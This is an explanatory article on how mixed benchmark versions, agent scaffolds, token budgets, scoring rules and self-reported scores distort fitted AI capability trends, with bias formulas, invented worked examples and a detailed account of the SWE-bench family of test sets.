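# How mixed benchmark versions, agent scaffolds and score sources distort AI capability trends

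## What is a capability trend dataset, and what does each score in it depend on?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare AI models. A *capability trend dataset* is a table of benchmark scores, each listed with the model's release date. Researchers fit a line or curve to the scores to estimate how fast AI is improving. Forecasters extend the trend to predict future scores, and at least one AI company has written a rate of progress into its safety policy.

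The scores in the table usually come from different people, who ran different versions of a test with different software and budgets. Fitting a line to them treats them as if one person had given every model the same test. A score's *measurement conditions* are everything besides the model that affects it: the questions, the scoring, the software, the budget and who ran the test. If these conditions change between the early rows and the late ones, part of the slope comes from that change rather than from the models.

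### From scores to a slope

Some of these datasets are tiny. The timeline in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) has 27 rows covering 2018 to 2026, each with a model, a benchmark, a score, a date and a source. In one row, dated May 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scores 43.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. In another, dated May 2024, GPT-4o scores 88.7. The GPT-3 row includes a note that the prompt contained five worked examples, but the GPT-4o row doesn't, so a reader can't tell whether the two models were tested in the same way.

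Epoch AI is a research group that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with index scores for 264 models.

Analysts then choose which rows to include, and many keep only a *frontier series*, the models that beat every earlier model at release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) forecasts three years ahead from such a series. This choice can change the slope considerably. In the table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI score of 130.00 in June 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150.00 in August 2025. A line through those two points rises about 18 points a year. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached 132.32 a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a frontier series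 excludes Claude, and a line from Gemini to GPT-5 rises less than 15 points a year. Gemini's confidence interval runs from 125.18 to 134.01, so it may not have been ahead. Published trends use more than two points, but frontier series are often short. The LessWrong discussion *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes an Anthropic slope of about 13.6 index points a year based on eight models.

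The simplest fit is a straight line, y = a + bt, where t is time in years and b is the slope. For quantities that grow by multiplication, analysts take logarithms first. The best-known of these quantities is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates it from timed human work. If the natural logarithm of the time horizon follows a straight line with slope b, the fitted trend doubles every ln 2 / b years, which is called its *doubling time*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year.

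Measuring an acceleration means comparing a trend's slope before and after some date. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score in April 2024. Two lines with a break between them are one possible shape for a trend, and Epoch AI's researchers tried eight in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early part of a series, checked its predictions against later models, added one observation and repeated. Three of four metrics showed acceleration. The best fit on those three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The researchers still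 found acceleration under four different ways of choosing and spacing the rows.

### Who uses the slope

Forecasters extend capability trends into the future. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capability to the end of 2030 from METR's table of 32 models. It measures capability by the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, and uses only the ten models whose names contain "gpt". This rule includes the open-weight gpt-oss-120b but would exclude OpenAI's o3.

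METR intends its capability measurements for governments too. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says the work will "feed directly into company risk management and government risk tracking". This evaluator's statement of purpose is weaker evidence than a government acting on a trend would be.

The clearest use is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the earlier rate, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Double the rate means as much progress in one year as the earlier rate would bring in two.

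In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross this threshold, based partly on the company's own version of the ECI. Recent models sat above the old trend line, but Anthropic interpreted the gap as a one-time jump rather than a steeper slope. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggested otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate as roughly twice the earlier rate (interval about 1.3 to 3) and notes that adding unreleased models had raised the index-based figure from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also used evidence that Anthropic redacted, so its conclusion does not depend on the index alone. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of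 what it expected from future models.

Errors in a slope can grow when people base further estimates on it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from a doubling of overall progress that progress in algorithms must be two to three times as fast as before. If research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, the boost to labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times.

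### What goes into one score

Epoch AI sorts the choices that affect a score into *benchmark setup*, which is how the tester runs the test, and *model access*, which is how the tester reaches the model.

The first part of the setup is the set of questions. One name often covers several *benchmark variants*, which are subsets, splits or numbered versions that don't all have the same questions or answers. Epoch's index has separate entries for the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Anthropic added problems to CoBench, its internal test of diagnosing engineering faults, and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with those in its August report.

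The tester also writes a prompt and sets a budget. A model that has to act over many steps needs an *agent scaffold* too, which is the software that lets it act, including prompts, tools, memory handling, retries and stopping rules. In one of Anthropic's tests, which asks models to design RNA sequences, each model made eight attempts, each with a budget of two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). In a second condition, the models got 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance through the scaffold, prompts and budget.

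Limits on attempts and tools might determine whether a trend shows acceleration. WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning coding, allows five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. It was the only one of the four metrics in Epoch AI's study that showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests the tight limits as a possible reason, but the study had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which is little data for detecting a change in the trend.

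Agents work in an execution environment, such as a virtual machine, which can fail. Infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. An agent with web access may also find the answers online.

The scoring rule alone can change the slope of a trend. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares four OpenAI models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, on the same 615 questions. Under standard scoring, which gives partial credit, the average score rises from 63.9% to 87.2%, a gain of 23.3 points. If only complete answers count, it rises from 13.2% to 47.6%, a gain of 34.4 points, which makes the slope nearly 50% steeper.

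Changing the test conditions partway through a series can cause a *level shift*, a one-time jump in scores that the models did not cause. An analyst can join the scores from before and after the change using a *bridge model*, which is measured under both sets of conditions, but one bridge model may not be enough. When Anthropic updated a multiple-choice virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 on the old version to 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter for its risk assessment, which seems fair, but no single correction would turn the old scores into the new ones.

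A model's name does not fully identify what the tester measured, because a score also depends on how the tester accessed the model. Epoch AI's table has entries such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "Claude Opus 4.5 (32k thinking)", where the brackets record how much reasoning the model could do. The programming interface can also affect the score. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user. Companies that host other developers' models can introduce further errors.

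More recently, safeguards have also begun to affect scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Yet they differ by 5.1 points on the agentic test Terminal-Bench, because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfere with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Paddo (2026), in the developer blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, adds that a classifier in front of the earlier Fable 5 had been sending the hardest tasks to another model, Opus 4.8, so a score under Fable's name was partly a score for Opus.

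Finally, scores differ in who reports them. A *self-reported score* comes from the model's developer, and an *independent run* comes from anyone else. Epoch AI publishes its own runs and results from outside sources, records the source of each, and acknowledges that it knows less about how the outside results were produced.

### GPQA Diamond, a simple case

GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* lists three versions, with 546, 448 and 198 questions. The smallest, GPQA Diamond, is also the hardest. Each question has four options and the model needs no tools, so the tester mainly chooses the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

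Testers still do it differently. Epoch AI compared four public implementations. Each is an *evaluation harness* or part of one: software that loads the questions, calls the model and scores the result. (Many writers also say "harness" for an agent scaffold.)

| Implementation | Instruction about the answer | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step; no set answer format | None | 0.0 for models reached through an interface |
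| OpenAI simple-evals | Think step by step; last line must give the letter in a set form | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
| Groq openbench | Last line must give the letter in a set form | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch then ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, at high reasoning effort, with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 77% has a standard error of about three points on a single run, so any score from 71% to 83% would be unremarkable. Scores also varied about as much between repeated runs of one implementation as between different prompts. The prompt may still have some effect, but this test is too small to show it.

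For older models the format could matter much more. Epoch AI's harness gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, and Epoch reports that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. That score reflects the model's ability to follow the format as much as its knowledge of science. If early models lose points this way and later ones don't, the slope of the trend is too steep.

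Agentic tests have all these sources of variation, plus the scaffold, tools, budget and environment. Epoch found that the choice of scaffold had the largest effect of any part of the setup. Testing practice has also changed along with the models. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* traces it from prompts with three to eight or more worked examples, through reasoning with tools, to agents doing whole pieces of work inside products. These changes correlate with time, so they can change a trend's slope, while differences that fall randomly across the years mostly add scatter.

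### Three readings of a score

People interpret the same score in different ways. Some take it to measure the model alone, tested with the same scaffold and budget as every other model. Others take it to measure the model together with its scaffold, which is what a customer uses, or the best result anyone has obtained. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually enough for comparing models, but would use leading products such as Claude Code to measure frontier capability. Tailoring the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the test.

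For example, the Mythos 5.1 score measures how capable both Mythos 5.1's and Fable 5.1's weights are, while the Fable 5.1 score measures what the product with safeguards can do. A table with a single "score" column can hold only one of these scores for Fable 5.1.

Which score to use depends on the question. Researchers assessing misuse risk need the best obtainable result, because attackers won't limit themselves to the standard scaffold. But to tell whether training now improves models faster than it used to, researchers need to hold the scaffold fixed. A model's best result is awkward to use in a time series because it can rise after release as people build better scaffolds. Unless someone reruns a 2024 model with 2026 tools, the model keeps its old score, and part of the trend's slope comes from better tools.

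## How do mixed measurement conditions change a fitted trend?

Better tools make a trend too steep only if later models are tested with them more often than earlier ones are. The size of the error depends on how many points the tools add and how quickly the share of models tested with them rises over time.

### The formula for the bias

Suppose a score depends on the model's release date and on one measurement condition:

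score = a + b·time + g·z + error

Here b is the true rate of progress. The variable z is 1 if the tester used a stronger agent scaffold and 0 if not, and g is the number of points that the scaffold adds. An analyst whose table has no column for the scaffold leaves out z and fits a straight line to scores and dates. The usual method, least squares, gives that line the slope

Cov(time, score) / Var(time)

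The variance, Var(time), measures how spread out the release dates are. The covariance, Cov(time, score), measures how far scores and dates rise together. Substituting the first equation for the score splits the covariance into b·Var(time), which comes from progress, and g·Cov(time, z), which comes from the scaffold. The error term adds nothing on average, provided it is unrelated to the date. Dividing by Var(time) gives

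fitted slope = b + g·Cov(time, z) / Var(time)

Statisticians call the second term *omitted-variable bias*. The fraction in it is the slope of a line fitted to the values of z, so it measures how fast the scaffold spreads. If the share of models with the stronger scaffold grows by 30 percentage points a year and the scaffold adds 10 points to a score, the fitted trend is too steep by 3 points a year.

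If early and late models are equally likely to get the stronger scaffold, the covariance is zero on average. The scaffold then only adds scatter, which widens the confidence interval without pushing the slope in either direction. (Random errors in the release dates do push it, towards zero, but not by much. In a series spread evenly over two years, errors with a standard deviation of a month flatten the slope by about 2%.)

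A real table usually omits several conditions, such as the prompt, the budget and the scoring rule, and each adds its own term to the slope. These terms can cancel, for example if scaffolds improve while testers adopt stricter scoring, but an analyst who hasn't recorded the conditions can't tell whether they do.

### Six invented models

In this invented example, six models are released one quarter apart and would score 40, 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60 under identical conditions. A stronger scaffold adds 10 points to any model's score.

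| Quarter | Same scaffold for all | Stronger scaffold on last three | Stronger scaffold on first three | Stronger scaffold on second and fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 44 | 44 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | 48 | 48 | 58 | 48 |
| 4 | 52 | 62 | 52 | 52 |
| 5 | 56 | 66 | 56 | 66 |
| 6 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Fitted slope, points a quarter | 4.00 | 6.57 | 1.43 | 4.00 |

The formula reproduces these slopes. The average date is quarter 3.5, and the squared distances of the six dates from it add up to 17.5. The last three models come 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 quarters after the average, for a total of 4.5. The bias is therefore 10 × 4.5 / 17.5, or 2.57 points a quarter. Giving the scaffold to the first three models instead reverses the sign of the bias.

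An analyst could not tell from the usual regression output that the slope of 6.57 is too high. The line explains 96% of the variation in the scores, and the slope's 95% confidence interval, 4.6 to 8.5, excludes the true value of 4. The line overstates the gain between the first and last models by 12.9 points, more than the 10 points the scaffold added, because a straight line has to tilt quite steeply to follow a step.

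If the first three models use the stronger scaffold, the interval runs from −0.5 to 3.4, so an analyst would find no clear progress even though the models improved by 20 points. This could happen if people had spent months building good scaffolds for the older models but had run the new models with only a basic scaffold.

The fitted slope is right when the second and fifth models get the scaffold, but its interval is very wide, from 0.2 to 7.8. The slope is right partly because the two models are equally far from the average date, one before it and one after. If two of the six models had been picked at random, the slope would typically have been off by about 1.2 points in either direction. A condition unrelated to date leaves the slope right on average, but most capability series are short enough that chance can still distort it.

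An analyst who knows which scaffold each model had can add the scaffold variable z to the regression. In the example, this recovers both the trend of 4 points a quarter and the 10-point scaffold effect. With noisy scores, it works less well when all the later models have the new scaffold, because date and scaffold are then strongly correlated, which roughly doubles the standard error of the slope. If the fourth model really was a jump in capability, the regression can't separate that jump from the scaffold effect unless someone runs a bridge model under both scaffolds.

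### False accelerations

Switching scaffolds at a single date produces a false acceleration as well as a wrong average slope. In the version of the example where the last three models have the stronger scaffold, an analyst who refits the line every quarter gets a slope of 4 after three models and 7 after both the fourth and the fifth. If six more models follow the original six, with the same scaffold and true progress, the slope gradually falls to 4.9. The analyst would see a sudden acceleration and then a gradual slowdown, even though the models improved by 4 points every quarter.

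Fitting separate lines before and after a break helps only if the break is in the right place. With a break between the third and fourth models, the fit correctly shows two lines with a slope of 4 and a 10-point gap between them. If the analyst puts the break one model earlier, the second line has a slope of 7, an apparent acceleration of 75%. Some analysts require the two lines to meet, which rules out a gap. Lines that meet at the third model have slopes of about 5.6 and 7.2. An analyst therefore needs to allow for a jump before comparing slopes. In September 2026, Anthropic interpreted the gap in its own index as a jump.

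The bias is larger in short series. If models are spread evenly over T years and a switch in conditions raises scores by g points for the final share p of the series, the fitted slope is too high by 6p(1 − p)g/T points a year. The bias is largest when the switch falls halfway. A 10-point jump in the middle of a five-year series adds 3 points a year to the slope, but in a two-year series it adds 7.5. Analysts looking for a recent acceleration often have two years of data or less.

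The same formula applies to the logarithms of time horizons, except that g now represents a multiplicative change. Suppose that time horizons truly double every seven months and that a new scaffold lengthens every model's time horizon by 50%. If testers adopt the scaffold halfway through a two-year series, the fitted doubling time is about 5.6 months.

### The best of several setups

The scaffold in the example really was better, but scores can rise without any improvement in models or scaffolds if testers try more setups and publish the best result.

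Suppose that a developer tries five setups on a model, all equally good, and that their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average setup scores what the model deserves. The best of five normally distributed scores, however, lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score is about 4.7 points too high. The excess grows with the number of tries:

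| Setups tried | Average excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 7.5 |

A constant excess would raise the whole series without changing its slope, but the slope gets steeper if developers try more setups over time. If a developer releases one equally capable model a year and reports the best score from one setup for the first, two for the second, five for the third and ten for the fourth, its models will appear to improve by about 2 points a year. These figures assume that the setups' scores vary independently. If the setups fail on the same questions, their scores will differ less and the excess will be smaller.

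A setup's lead over the others will persist in a second run if the setup is better, but not if the lead was due to luck. Even if it persists, the score isn't evidence that the newer model is better than the older one unless someone searched for the older model's best setup in the same way.

Leaderboards have a similar selection effect, because the top model is partly there by luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries, many of them a model with a scaffold, had attempted the same 500 tasks. They repeatedly ranked the entries on a smaller random sample of the tasks and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that the top score was inflated by 0.9 points. Correcting for this lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%.

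That is far less than 4.7 points, but records on this test also rise in small steps. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not separate the top 13 entries from each other. They tested their method by choosing the winner on half the tasks and scoring it on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. The correction covers only luck in the choice of tasks, so it leaves out the added effect of any search a developer did before submitting an entry.

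A frontier series makes selection bias worse because it keeps lucky scores and drops unlucky ones. If ten models with the same true score are released one after another, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points, then on average about three of them set a record, counting the first, and the best score ends up 6.2 points above the true one. Because the series tracks the best score so far, it can't slope downwards even if the models' true scores fall.

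Fitting only record-setting models can also introduce bias where mixed conditions had caused none. In the six-model example, the slope stayed at 4 when the second and fifth models had the stronger scaffold. A frontier series keeps only the first, second and fifth models, which scored 40, 54 and 66, because the others scored below a record set with the stronger scaffold. The slope through those three is 5.9.

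### Why ten points are not always ten points

So far the scaffold has added the same 10 points to every model. On a real test, the gain must shrink as scores approach 100%, since a model at 95% has only 5 points left to gain.

Many analysts therefore convert scores to the *logit* scale. For a share p of correct answers, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

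A score of 50% has odds of 1 and a logit of 0, while a score of 90% has odds of 9 and a logit of about 2.2. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, which adds 0.41 logits, and removes a fifth of the wrong answers. Going from 80% to 90% adds 0.81 logits, twice as much, and removes half of the wrong answers.

A scaffold that multiplies every model's odds of success by 1.5 raises all their scores by the same amount in logits, but the gain in percentage points depends on the starting score. A model at 50% rises to 60%, while one at 90% rises to 93.1% and one at 10% to 14.3%. An analyst who measures the 10-point gain on a mid-range model and subtracts it from every score will overcorrect the low and high scores.

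The choice of scale can also affect whether a series seems to be speeding up. Scores of 50%, 70% and 85% in three successive years look like a slowdown, with gains of 20 and then 15 percentage points. In logits, the gains are 0.85 and then 0.89, a slight speedup.

A score of 0% or 100% has no finite logit. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%, so the analyst should subtract the part of the score that guessing would explain before converting scores to logits. Errors in the answer key put the ceiling below 100%, and near that ceiling the logits of raw scores understate progress.

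Converting scores to a logit scale also doesn't give benchmarks a natural unit of progress, because the mix of questions still shapes the curve. If 40 of a test's 200 questions depend on the same technique, a model that masters it gains 20 percentage points at once, and its score jumps on the logit scale too.

### Effects that differ from model to model

Even in logits, a change of conditions may help some models more than others, and then no single correction can remove its effect. Suppose the stronger scaffold adds 6, 10 and 14 points to the last three of the six invented models, which is still 10 on average. Subtracting 10 from each of those three scores gives a series of 40, 44, 48, 48, 56 and 64. The overall slope is 4.5 points a quarter, close to the true slope of 4. But the first three models now rise by 4 points a quarter and the last three by 8, so the pace of improvement falsely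 appears to double.

If a new measurement condition adds gᵢ points to model i's score and the analyst subtracts a constant c from every score measured under that condition, an error of gᵢ − c remains in each. The analyst can choose c so that these errors average zero, but if gᵢ grows with release date, they still increase over time.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether such effects grow or shrink with release date. It ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with one scaffold, and varied the token budget and the number of attempts. Raising the budget on FrontierMath from one million to ten million tokens added 11.7 points on average, with a spread of 11 points. The scores of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while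 most later models kept improving. A table that gives every model the smaller budget will therefore tend to understate the newer models, and a trend fitted to it will be too shallow to measure what models can do with more tokens.

Extra attempts had the opposite pattern. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. If testers had given every model ten short attempts, the trend would therefore have been flatter than with one long attempt. Letting a model resubmit its answer had no consistent effect on the trend. Newer models tended to gain less on Terminal-Bench and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert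 knowledge, but perhaps slightly more on the medical test HealthBench.

Six models are a small sample for detecting a pattern over time, and the FrontierMath results rest on only 12 problems. Still, the differences in direction are enough to rule out a standard adjustment for "more compute". McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at the same budgets, across a wide range that all the models share.

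Using one set of conditions throughout removes the mixing, but the slope still depends on which conditions the tester chose. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests agents with and without "skills", which are written specifications for handling a type of task. It fits least-squares lines to scores against release dates. Task completion rises by 1.14 points a month without the skill and by 1.32 with it. A score for how well agents follow the required process rises by 2.17. Chance might explain the difference between the first two slopes, but the third is much steeper, so a rate of progress on this benchmark means little unless the analyst names the score.

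### A prompt format that favoured newer models

The clearest historical case of an effect that grew with release date concerns the wording of multiple-choice questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 open base models, which have not been further trained as chat assistants, from before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report practices that prepare a model for tests, such as mixing question-and-answer material into the training data. At equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of multistep math problems.

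Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then ran MMLU, ARC Challenge (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) in both multiple-choice and *cloze* formats. The multiple-choice prompt, normally used for MMLU, lists four lettered options and asks the model to choose one. The cloze prompt, normally used for the other two tests, contains only the question, and the harness takes whichever answer the model rates as the most probable continuation.

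| Test | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The gaps are in percentage points, at equal training compute. Only those in the multiple-choice column are statistically significant, and all three favour the newer models. Switching ARC from the cloze to the multiple-choice format therefore helped newer models by about 12 points more than older ones, although the questions were the same. Memorising the test questions is an unlikely explanation, because it should have helped in the cloze format too. More probably, the newer models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions.

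For the correction in the last column, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same roughly 100,000 multiple-choice examples, taken from other tests, before measuring it again. Older models gained far more from this than newer ones, and the gap nearly vanished. They also created the gap on purpose by giving this kind of training only to a copy of each older model. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and, when trained on mathematical examples, by 22.3 points on GSM8K. The difference disappeared after both groups received further training.

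A slope fitted to scores from MMLU's usual format therefore partly measures how quickly developers taught their models to take multiple-choice tests. After the correction, progress since November 2023 at a given level of training compute was about a sixth as large as it had seemed. The rise in MMLU scores isn't an illusion, though, because much of it came from using more compute, which this comparison holds fixed.

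Using cloze prompts throughout would solve only part of the problem. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, tracks MMLU scores during the training of one model, OLMo-7B-0424. The model's multiple-choice scores stayed at chance level until about 400 billion tokens of training, while its cloze scores were already rising. Later the cloze scores levelled off and the multiple-choice scores overtook them. Cloze prompts can therefore hide gains among strong models, which may be why some gaps in the cloze column are small. The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence because fine-tuning closes the gap in the multiple-choice format.

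Later work suggests that no format is neutral. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) finds that the better format depends on the task for nearly all the models tested, and that showing a model up to ten worked examples often fails to make up for using the worse format. Giving every model the same preparation has worked better. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their models had up to 14 billion parameters, and the largest in the 2024 study had 70 billion, so the effect may be larger or smaller for the frontier models in most trend datasets. Outsiders mostly can't check this, because they would have to fine-tune closed models.

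Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended the idea to mathematical reasoning. They gave each model a short round of reinforcement learning, first on one question with a known answer and then on the test questions without their answers, where they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. In published results, specially trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had led the base model by an average of 27 points, but most of that lead disappeared after the extra round of training. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output and stayed ahead.

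## Which SWE-bench does a SWE-bench score refer to?

SWE-bench is one of the most widely quoted tests of AI coding, but at least eight sets of problems share the name, ranging from 50 problems to 2,294. Switching between these sets can distort a trend in scores, and so can a change of prompt format, even when the questions stay the same.

Every set uses the same kind of task. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request (an "issue") that a software project's developers have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, and has to edit the code. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, two groups of tests determine whether it succeeded. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the edit, which checks that the edit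 hasn't broken anything else. The agent can't see the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass. A SWE-bench score is the percentage of problems the agent solves.

The tests come from the developers' own fix, so some check details that the issue doesn't mention. In one problem from the scikit-learn library, the tests require a warning with the exact wording the developers agreed on in a discussion that the agent never sees.

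### The SWE-bench family

| Set | Problems | Selection | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (original) | 2,294 | Issues from 12 public Python projects | October 2023 |
| Lite | 300 | Easier subset of the original | Before August 2024 |
| Verified | 500 | Subset of the original that passed human review | August 2024 |
| Verified Mini | 50 | Random subset of Verified | Undated |
| Pro, public | 731 | New problems from 11 public projects | September 2025 |
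| Pro, commercial | 276 | New problems from 18 startups' private code | September 2025 |
| Pro, held-out | 858 | New problems from 12 other public projects, kept back to detect overfitting | September 2025 |
| Pro V2, public | 642 | Validated version of the public split | September 2026 |

Sources also report other sizes for the original SWE-bench. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) puts it at 1,600 problems, perhaps because OpenAI had people review 1,699 of the original problems when it built Verified.

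Scale AI designed Pro to be harder than Verified. Pro excludes fixes of ten lines or fewer, and its reference solutions change 107 lines on average (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). About two fifths of the problems in Verified are quick fixes that average five lines. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page and Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* launch post give the same sizes for the three 2025 splits, which total 1,865 problems.

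The evidence for V2 is less direct. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, reports that V2 was released in September 2026 and cites the documentation in Scale's code repository, but Scale's leaderboard page still describes only the 731-problem public set.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro's splits aren't interchangeable. In Morph's copy of Scale's results, GPT-5.4 scores 59.1% on the public split and 43.4% on the commercial one, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 51.9% and 47.1%. Both models ran with the same scaffold on both splits. GPT-5.4 falls behind on the commercial split, but that split has only 276 problems, so a gap of under four points could be chance. A table that lists "SWE-bench Pro" without the split could therefore be off by about 5 points for one model and 16 for another.

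### From the original set to Verified

OpenAI built Verified because it suspected that many of the original problems were unfair. It hired 93 software developers and had three of them review each of 1,699 problems. If even one reviewer found a serious fault, such as a vague description or tests that reject valid solutions, OpenAI removed the problem, which eliminated 68.3% of the problems reviewed. From the rest, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the others at random.

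It then tested GPT-4o with Agentless, an open-source scaffold. The model solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of Verified. A chart that switches from the original set to Verified therefore jumps by about 17 points with no change in the model or the scaffold.

Suppose the chart runs from October 2023, when the original set appeared, to February 2026, with models spread evenly and a switch to Verified in August 2024. If every model gains 17 points from the switch, the fitted slope is about 10 points a year too high, according to the formula for a level shift.

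The gain from switching to Verified probably differs by model. If Verified were a fair sample of the solvable problems in the original set, and no model could solve the rest, GPT-4o's scores of 16% on the original and 33.2% on Verified would imply that about 48% of the original problems were solvable. Any model's original score would then be about 48% of its Verified score. A model at 80% on Verified would score about 39% on the original, a gap of 41 points compared with GPT-4o's 17. An analyst who subtracted 17 points from every Verified score would therefore remove less than half of the gap for recent models scoring near 80%.

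This estimate is rough because OpenAI ran each scaffold only once and Verified has easier problems overall. Tasks of more than an hour make up about 22% of the original set but only 9% of Verified. Verified also draws more heavily on the web framework Django, which supplies 46% of its problems and 37% of the original set, according to the counts in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). But OpenAI found that scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones, so the easier mix can't explain the whole jump.

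Lite's higher scores do seem to come from its easier mix of problems. In early August 2024 the leading agents scored 20% on the original set and 43% on Lite, but OpenAI saw no comparable rise among problems of similar difficulty. An analyst who knows how hard each problem is could correct for most of the difference between the original set and Lite by reweighting the problems. That wouldn't work for Verified, because the impossible problems are spread across all levels of difficulty.

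### When a few problems are missing

Even scores labelled "Verified" don't always cover all 500 problems. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but all 500 for later models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on Epoch's machines. For example, some need network access, and others need conflicting software versions.

The possible error is easy to work out. Suppose a tester drops d problems, and the model solves a share s of the problems that remain and would have solved a share r of the dropped ones. Then

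reported score − score on all 500 = (d / 500) × (s − r)

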